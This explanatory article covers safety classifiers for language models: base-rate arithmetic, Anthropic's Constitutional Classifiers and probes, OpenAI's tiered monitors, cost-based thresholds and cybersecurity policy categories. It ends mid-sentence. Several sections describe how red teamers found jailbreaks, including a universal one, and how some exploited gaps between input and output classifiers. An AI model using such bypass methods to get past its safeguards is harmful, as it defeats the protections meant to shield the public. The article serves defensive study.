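# Blocking harmful requests and wrongly refusing legitimate ones: the trade-off in safety classifiers for language models

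## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the language model it monitors, that scores requests or answers for signs of harm and can block them. AI companies rely on classifiers most in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a single answer could contribute to serious damage. Classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some legitimate ones. A company that makes its classifier stricter to catch more harmful requests will usually block more legitimate ones too.

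A developer might paste a few hundred lines of code into a chat and ask the model to find and fix any security flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from someone who plans to patch the program or from someone who plans to break into it. If the code is open source, both people can submit the same file with the same request. They act differently only after they get the answer, when the classifier has already made its decision. The developer then installs the fix, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in.

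Security researchers call such capabilities dual use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier that reads text has little access to either, because an attacker can claim to own the code just as the developer can.

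### From text to score to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set value, the system stops the answer at that point.

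A safety classifier usually checks more than the latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

The classifier outputs a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. Some systems produce more than one score. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes classifiers that rate prompts and responses for both the probability and the severity of harm, and Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that customers can block on probability alone or on probability and severity together. Severity matters for rare, grave harms. A question about a dangerous virus may be the one a developer most wants to block, even if it is very probably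 innocent.

The threshold turns the score into a decision. If the developer's request about the code scores 0.55 and the threshold is 0.6, it goes through. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks it, along with every attacker's request that scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) notes of its detector for models that handle images and text. In that paper's experiments, most classes of unsafe request stayed easy to tell from safe ones across a range of thresholds. One class overlapped with the safe requests, and moving the threshold mainly changed how many of that class the detector caught and how many safe requests it wrongly blocked in exchange.

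Developers commonly set the threshold by first deciding how many wrongful blocks they will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying under preset limits on false alarms. How many attacks a classifier can catch under such a limit depends on how its scores are distributed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a safety classifier and had it write out its reasoning before each verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. The written reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong, so raising the threshold could no longer separate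 wrongly flagged texts from correctly flagged ones. Reasoning improves accuracy on average, but under the 1% limit, the kind of setting a company would actually use, the classifier caught more unsafe texts without it (40.0%).

### What follows a block

The simplest consequence is a refusal. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request on Anthropic's programming interface returns an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a label for the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. The block can come before any output or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, the software that made the request has to treat the text it received as incomplete.

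A gentler option is fallback, in which the system passes the blocked request to a less capable model. In Claude's apps, the user sees a notice, the new answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can set off the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Fallback does not guarantee an answer, because the weaker model has its own safeguards, and Anthropic offers no fallback for some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. When fallback works, the developer in the example still gets an answer after a wrongful block, but a worse one.

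Other consequences are less visible. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A flag can also let a small group of approved human reviewers read the conversation. One reason Anthropic gives for keeping records is that some attacks show up only as a pattern across many requests. In categories where it measures few false positives, Anthropic also charges for requests that a classifier stops before any output. The charge is meant to make large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive.

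### Blocks by the classifier and refusals by the model

The main model can also decline requests without a separate classifier, because developers train it to turn down clearly malicious ones. In an example from OpenAI, a model declines to write an exploit for a known vulnerability and offers a version scanner and detection rules instead. When the model itself declines a legitimate request, the error is an over-refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a model's refusal and a classifier's block return the same stop reason, and that the category label identifies a classifier block.

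Whether a wrong refusal came from the classifier or the main model matters to the developer who has to fix it, though it may not matter to the user. A developer can correct an oversensitive classifier by moving its threshold or retraining it, but neither step changes what the main model tends to refuse.

Published figures often blur the difference between a model's refusals and a classifier's blocks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement of the research by Sharma and colleagues, uses "over-refusals" for harmless content that the classifiers flag. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter named Jev, counts a prompt as unanswered whether the model declined it or the filter blocked it. This measures the whole system fairly but leaves the filter's share unclear. That share may be smaller than it looks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already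 Refuses* (2026) found that monitors were more likely to flag harmful requests the model had refused than ones it had answered. A classifier that does this can have a high detection rate but add little protection, since the harmful requests that matter most are the ones the model would answer.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Every request is either harmful or legitimate, and the classifier either blocks it or lets it pass.

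| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Harm blocked (true positive) | Harm missed (false negative) |
| **Legitimate request** | Wrongful block (false positive) | Legitimate request allowed (true negative) |

A request is "legitimate" here if the developer's policy is meant to allow it. Suppose a virologist asks an honest question about a pathogen, and the policy blocks the whole subject. The virologist gets no answer, but the block is not a false positive because the classifier did what its developer intended. Developers may also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, but Anthropic does count the harmless requests blocked this way as false positives.

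Four rates follow from the table:

- Blocking rate, also called recall = harm blocked ÷ all harmful requests
- False-positive rate = wrongful blocks ÷ all legitimate requests
- Precision = harm blocked ÷ all blocks
- Base rate = harmful requests ÷ all requests

The blocking rate looks only at harmful requests and the false-positive rate only at legitimate ones, so neither changes merely because harm becomes more or less common. Precision mixes the two groups and changes a great deal. If b is the base rate, r the blocking rate and f the false-positive rate, then

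precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This formula is Bayes' theorem applied to blocked requests. The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and blocked, and the denominator is that share plus the share that is legitimate and blocked.

### Why most blocks can hit harmless requests

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A classifier with a blocking rate of 99% stops 99 of the 100 and misses one. The other 999,900 requests are legitimate, and the total number of errors depends on how many of them the classifier wrongly blocks.

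| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 99 | about 17% |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 99 | about 2% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 99 | about 0.2% |

Even in the top row, where the classifier wrongly blocks only 1 in 2,000 legitimate requests, about five of every six blocks are mistakes. In the middle row, there are roughly fifty wrongful blocks for each correct one. Mistakes outnumber correct blocks, even though the classifier is good at telling the two groups apart, because there are ten thousand times as many legitimate requests as harmful ones. Wrongly blocking a tiny fraction of the legitimate requests therefore produces more blocks than catching nearly all of the harmful ones.

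Improving the blocking rate barely raises precision. A classifier that blocked all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of 16.7% in the top row instead of 16.5%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the base rate.

Neglecting this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy, and it was a known problem in computer security well before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, twenty of them traces of an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only around 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would have stopped paying attention by then. When a classifier blocks requests automatically,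 false alarms instead affect users, whose legitimate requests are refused. Axelsson's concern still applies when people have to review what the classifier flags.

Test results tend to hide the problem, because test sets contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. If half of the invented requests were harmful, the classifier in the middle row would have a precision of 99.5%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time, but in traffic with 2% attacks it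 raised twelve false alerts for every true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misconduct, adjusts for rarity by computing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. Even at that fairly generous rate, two of the tested models were wrong in most of the cases they flagged.

A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on the traffic it is measured on. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of a pool of ordinary user messages; on messages from a different chat service, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. Abbasi and colleagues varied only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and their detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A rate measured on general conversation is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a team of security engineers, whose ordinary work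 resembles an attack.

A low-precision classifier can still be worth using. In the middle row, the classifier blocks 99 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 200. Many people would accept those rates if the harm is a mass-casualty weapon and a wrong block leads to a slightly weaker answer, but few would if the harm is minor and a wrong block ends a day's work. Judging whether the rates are acceptable therefore requires some view of how bad each kind of error is.

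The 99% blocking rate in the example is also not fixed against a determined adversary, who will rephrase a blocked request and try again. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting that obtains an answer the safeguards should have blocked. Developers look for bypasses through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single approach that works reliably on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one leaked answer may be of little use to a novice, whereas a universal jailbreak provides help at each step. If one person with such a method sent all 100 harmful requests in the example, the classifier might stop none of them, even though its blocking rate on the developer's test set would still be 99%.

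## How the classifiers are built and run

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks in particular. Sharma and colleagues described the first version in early 2025, and Anthropic has modeled later classifiers on it. Anthropic's researchers write plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow, and a language model generates training examples from those rules. When a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting real ones by hand.

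### From written rules to a trained classifier

The written rules are called the classifier constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. It also has a much longer list of harmless topics, such as common medications, high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. The harmless list includes phishing and insider trading. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with those either, but this classifier is only for chemical weapons, and the extra entries train it not to flag wrongdoing in general.

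A detailed harmless list reduces wrongful blocks. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained without one also resisted attacks less well. A likely reason is that a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher blocking threshold to stay within the same false-alarm limit, so it misses more attacks.

The researchers produce the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to answer requests without regard to harm. This model writes requests on each topic in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. In a step called augmentation, software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known bypasses, while keeping their meaning. An automated attacker adds new bypass attempts, and outside contractors supply ordinary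 harmless conversations.

Poor training examples can make the classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues advise checking that the generated attacks draw harmful answers from an unguarded model, and that requests labeled benign aren't so close to the boundary that their labels become unreliable. Excluding these borderline requests keeps the training data clean, but it probably also leaves the classifier with few examples of the dual-use requests that are hardest to judge.

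The researchers then fine-tune two language models on the data, meaning that they train existing models further for this one task. One becomes the input classifier and the other the output classifier, which has the harder job because it has to judge unfinished answers. The training procedure compares its prediction after every token with the label of the finished answer. The prediction at token t is a mixture:

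prediction = (1 − ω) × score at t + ω × highest score up to t

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, each token's score counts on its own, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the classifier is used: a single score above the threshold permanently stops the answer.

An output classifier can recognize a harmful answer but stop it only after some harmful information has appeared. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to bypass attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each answer that the output classifier stopped and cut it off where the block would have occurred. Only 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, contained harmful information.

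### The 2025 results

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to deploy. Anthropic used this version in the best-known test, a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying.

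None of the 113 submitted reports showed answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports showed answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, none showed answers to more than five. One report had looked like a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from an error in the software around the classifier, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

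The bounty shows that a very strict classifier can hold off skilled attackers for a long time, but it is weak evidence about a classifier that ordinary users would tolerate. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer harmless list, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model, and trained it on the chemical-weapons constitution. In a test of 10,000 synthetic bypass attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model under protection, from 86% to 4.4%.

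This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry and also depended on how much the constitution covered. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules on weapons of mass destruction, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

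The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from reading input. In the sample that the researchers used to estimate compute, the average request had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of answer, and a classifier had to process all of them. An obvious way to reduce this overhead is to avoid running a full language model over every request.

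On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training. An input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is low because many participants had softened their questions to get past the safeguards, so even a model without classifiers gave less harmful answers.

In February 2025 Anthropic also let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's account, four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but a determined member of the public could still find one within days.

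### Judging the whole exchange

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, published a successor called *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two original classifiers. The output classifier checked answers without the question, so it could miss those that seem harmless on their own. Other requests become recognizable as harmful only once the model starts to respond, and the input classifier had no access to the response.

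Such bypasses often made the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one bypass and to 32.3% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other bypasses that reduced the model's accuracy less.

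Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it, reading the two together. In a new round of red teaming, participants again tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. The researchers counted a bypass as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 such bypasses in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well.

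### Why the first stage can afford false alarms

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier checks all traffic and sends anything it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can't refuse requests itself.

In Anthropic's final design, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, that would be 55,000 requests. Blocking them all would make the service unusable for many people. Instead, the second stage would clear nearly all of them and refuse about 500, or 0.05% of the total.

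For legitimate requests, the two error rates multiply:

overall false-positive rate = share escalated × share of those wrongly blocked

When the first stage escalates 5.5% of requests, the second stage can wrongly block about 0.9% of the legitimate requests it receives and still keep the overall rate at 0.05%. A single classifier could wrongly block only 0.05% of all legitimate requests to achieve the same rate. The advantage of two stages is somewhat smaller than the gap between 0.9% and 0.05%, because the requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like harmful ones.

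The blocking rates also multiply, which reduces the share of harmful requests the system stops. If the first stage escalates 95 of the 100 harmful requests and the second stage blocks 95% of those, the system stops about 90. Even a perfect second stage would stop only 95, because the five that the first stage missed never reach it. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept the extra false alarms. In their first two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of their own red-teaming examples and sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage.

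That version used a language model for each stage, and the first needed about a third as much compute per request as the second. If the second stage takes 1 unit of compute for each request it checks, running the first stage on all traffic takes 0.33 units per request, and running the second on a tenth of the traffic adds an average of 0.10. The first stage thus accounts for about 77% of the total compute, so any large further saving had to come from replacing it.

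### Probes

The replacement was a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry much of the information it uses to choose the next word. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A standard function then converts the sum z into a probability. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues using an open model from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate small language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

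Training a probe to work on unfinished answers takes care, because two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. If every token were given its conversation's final label, the probe would learn to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block, and weighted each position in the text in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. As a result, the probe receives almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

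On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, the best probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the language-model classifier also tended to make different mistakes, more so than two language-model classifiers did. This makes them useful in combination, since an attack that gets past one may not get past the other. In the final design, the second stage doesn't discard the probe's score. It computes

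final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, slightly on the harmless side. If the classifier score were −1, the combined score would be 0.65, and a system with its threshold at zero would block the answer.

### What the successor's figures mean

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own version of the 2025 pair.

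| Design | Computing cost (2025-style pair = 100%) | High-risk bypasses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

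The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The researchers ran the system in "shadow" mode, scoring real requests without blocking any. The figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the system would have wrongly refused at most about one request in 2,000. It is an average over all users, and the probe's results on scientific questions suggest that the system would wrongly refuse biologists and chemists more often.

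The probe's main benefit was lower computing costs. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refused even fewer requests than the final one. They also compare the 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025, which is more than seven times higher, but the older figure came from a different classifier and different traffic.

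The final design needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four, and about 29 times less than the 2025-style pair. This makes it practical for a company to check every request.

The evidence on robustness is more limited. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one high-risk bypass and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. At the rate for the 2025-style pair, the same number of attempts would be expected to produce between three and four high-risk bypasses. If bypasses are found independently at that rate, the chance of finding at most one is about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards since the earlier rounds. Bounty programs can miss jailbreaks, too. For the version with two language-model stages,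 participants found no bypass that answered all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

### The cybersecurity version on Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic later adapted the design to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language-model classifier then examines the escalated conversations, and the system combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a blocked request is sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

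Anthropic built the classifiers' training data from cyber conversations that broke its rules, altering them to resemble the bypasses it worried about most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red teamers. It also weighted the data toward long tasks in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with little supervision, because it regards these as the main route to widespread abuse. An agent can work through many targets, whereas a chat about one software flaw may help one attacker a little.

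In this version, the first stage sorts requests by subject. This works well for most users, whose requests are unrelated to security and never reach the second stage. It protects security engineers from wrongful blocks much less, because it is likely to escalate most of their requests. The second classifier then has to distinguish defensive requests from attacks almost unaided, so the whole system's false-positive rate for these users is close to that of the second classifier.

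### OpenAI and Google

The system described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also starts with a fast check of whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. This first tier includes classifiers that read the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probes, and an updated version of the topic classifiers from earlier models. If any of them flags the conversation, it goes to a second tier, a language model that reasons about the answer, assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk.

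For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a step that Anthropic doesn't describe for its own systems. When the model's activations suggest that it may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs. If the check finds no harm, the answer continues, so a false alarm at this point causes a short wait instead of a refusal.

OpenAI compares its second tier to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it released that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform this approach, and the reasoning takes considerable time and computing power. Running such a model only on flagged conversations reduces both. It may also ease a problem found by Chegini and colleagues,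 who report that reasoning classifiers do poorly when they may flag only a tiny share of safe texts. If the first tier sends 5% of traffic to the second, a 1% false-positive rate in the second tier wrongly blocks only 0.05% of all traffic.

That report also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, for OpenAI's internal safety reasoner. It scored 82.8% and 81.3% on two public sets of moderation examples. These sets cover ordinary content moderation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the reasoner handles biology or cybersecurity.

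SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that were wrongly refused also rose, from about 1% to 4.7%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the monitors' blocks. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

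Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) is about the level of risk at which safeguards become necessary. It defines capability levels for misuse in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it treats safeguards on deployed models separately from the security of the models themselves. The company's *Frontier safety* page refers readers to reports on individual models for test results and plans for safeguards. One of these, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers the same misuse risks, along with the automation of AI research and an exploratory approach to models that act against their developers' intentions.

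## Deciding what to block in cybersecurity

The developer of a classifier has to decide which kinds of request count as harmful and where to set the threshold for blocking doubtful cases. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may find that the policy forbids the whole job, and only a change of policy would help. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug may be blocked even though the policy clearly allows the request, because it looks a little like an attack. Fixing this requires a different threshold or a more accurate classifier.

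### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and published the policy behind the model's cybersecurity classifiers in July. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; breaking out of a virtual machine | Block for general users |
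| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; analyzing logs after an attack | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. This reason fits ransomware better than some other items. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practice evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

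High-risk dual use covers work that deliberately imitates an attack. Security professionals do this every day, and only their authorization distinguishes it from crime. Anthropic planned to block this work until it could better limit access to trusted people, and its *Cyber Verification Program* now makes much of it available to verified professionals. Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive, and benign use has almost no potential for abuse.

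Some prohibited requests closely resemble benign ones. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it (taking it apart to learn how it works) is benign. Both can start with the same file, so the classifier has to classify the request by what the user wants done with the file. These classifiers don't cover other misconduct, such as cheating in games or running scams without malware. Separate classifiers block some of it, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of it harmful.

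### Finding a flaw and writing an exploit

Anthropic allows some searching for flaws because a defender has to know about a flaw to fix it. Security researchers have long held that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do, and the US government has taken the same view. An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit. Attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or from the patch that fixes the flaw, so Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits.

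This rule also hinders defenders, who write exploits to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. OpenAI gives that as a reason for letting vetted users create exploits.

Anthropic generally tolerates flaw finding, but it wants to block "high-uplift" cases, meaning flaws that other widely available models can't easily find and that usually take a top expert to find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it too. What Anthropic blocks therefore depends on what competitors have released. The same request could be high-risk in June and low-risk by December because other models have caught up.

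The exception is also hard to apply because a request to check a file for flaws doesn't show how well hidden they are. A classifier may be able to detect that only from the answer, if at all. Anthropic later changed how it treated flaw finding in source code.

### The safety margin

The classifier can't always tell which category a request belongs to, so Anthropic adds a safety margin of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

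The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier underrates, and it also gives some protection against bypasses. A weak bypass may let through only requests that are slightly over the blocking threshold. If the margin is wide, those requests are probably harmless, and the dangerous ones remain blocked. Anthropic considers the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 to be of this kind.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners but released Fable 5 to the public, with the safeguards as the main difference between the two. A harmful request that the safeguards missed could therefore use abilities that no earlier public Claude model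 had. Anthropic expected the extra wrongful blocks to frustrate users and accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Anthropic describes this choice in words, but decision theory has a simple formula for it. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of a wrongful block and M the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then

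expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of allowing = p × M

Blocking is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%, so even a request that is 99.9% likely to be innocent is blocked. Among requests right at the threshold, the classifier blocks 10,000 legitimate ones for each harmful one it stops, and the harm done by those wrongful blocks equals the harm prevented. A developer who believes that M is thousands of times larger than C can therefore be expected to set a wide safety margin.

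The p in the formula is a true probability, which a classifier's raw score often isn't. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, and it gives a request a score of 0.5. That score provides no evidence either way, so in the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, the true probability that this request is harmful would still be the base rate of 0.01%. That is almost exactly the threshold when M is 10,000 times C. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore treat a miss as about 10,000 times worse than a wrongful block, even though it appears to weigh the two errors equally.

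A more capable model raises M. If M rises from 10,000 to 100,000 times C, the threshold falls from 0.01% to 0.001%. Anthropic argued similarly about biology, where it accepted many false positives because misuse of Fable 5 could be catastrophic. A more capable model may also attract more attackers, which raises p for a request with the same wording. But a more capable model also raises C, because a blocked user loses access to something better.

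Fallback lowers C, because the user loses only the difference between Fable 5's answer and that of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this "a far better experience" than a refusal. If fallback removes nine-tenths of the loss from a wrongful block, the threshold falls to about a tenth of its old value, and the developer can justify blocking many more requests. But an attacker also gets the weaker model's answer, so M should count only the harm that Fable 5 would add to what Opus 4.8 makes possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. If so, fallback greatly reduces C but barely changes M.

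M should also exclude any help that an attacker could get from tools outside the company. Anthropic's draft scale for grading bypasses uses Log4Shell as an example, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had made a model reveal Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could find it, Anthropic would rate the bypass as serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer gives an attacker nothing new and the rating falls to zero. In the formula, M is then zero and the threshold is 1, so there is no reason to block.

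If several companies measure harm this way, each can correctly say that its model adds little to what the others already offer, even if attackers have gained a great deal from all of them together.

### The trade-off curve

The formula gives a threshold for a single request. To see how a threshold affects a whole service, developers plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the blocking rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A stricter threshold moves the system up the curve, blocking more harmful requests and more legitimate ones. The curve usually flattens toward the top because the last few harmful requests look most like ordinary work.

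The table below gives three invented points on one curve, again for 1,000,000 requests of which 100 are harmful. The last three columns show the total loss from errors, in units of C, for three values of M.

| Setting | Blocking rate | False-positive rate | Cost if M = 100C | Cost if M = 10,000C | Cost if M = 100,000C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.05% | 2,500 | 200,500 | 2,000,500 |
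| Medium | 95% | 0.5% | 5,500 | 55,000 | 505,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 50,100 | 60,000 | 150,000 |

The medium setting, for example, wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests and misses five harmful ones. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block (M = 10,000C), its total harm is about 5,000C + 5 × 10,000C = 55,000C. The lenient setting has the lowest total when a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the strict setting has the lowest when a miss is 100,000 times as bad.

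With b as the base rate, making the classifier stricter is worthwhile as long as

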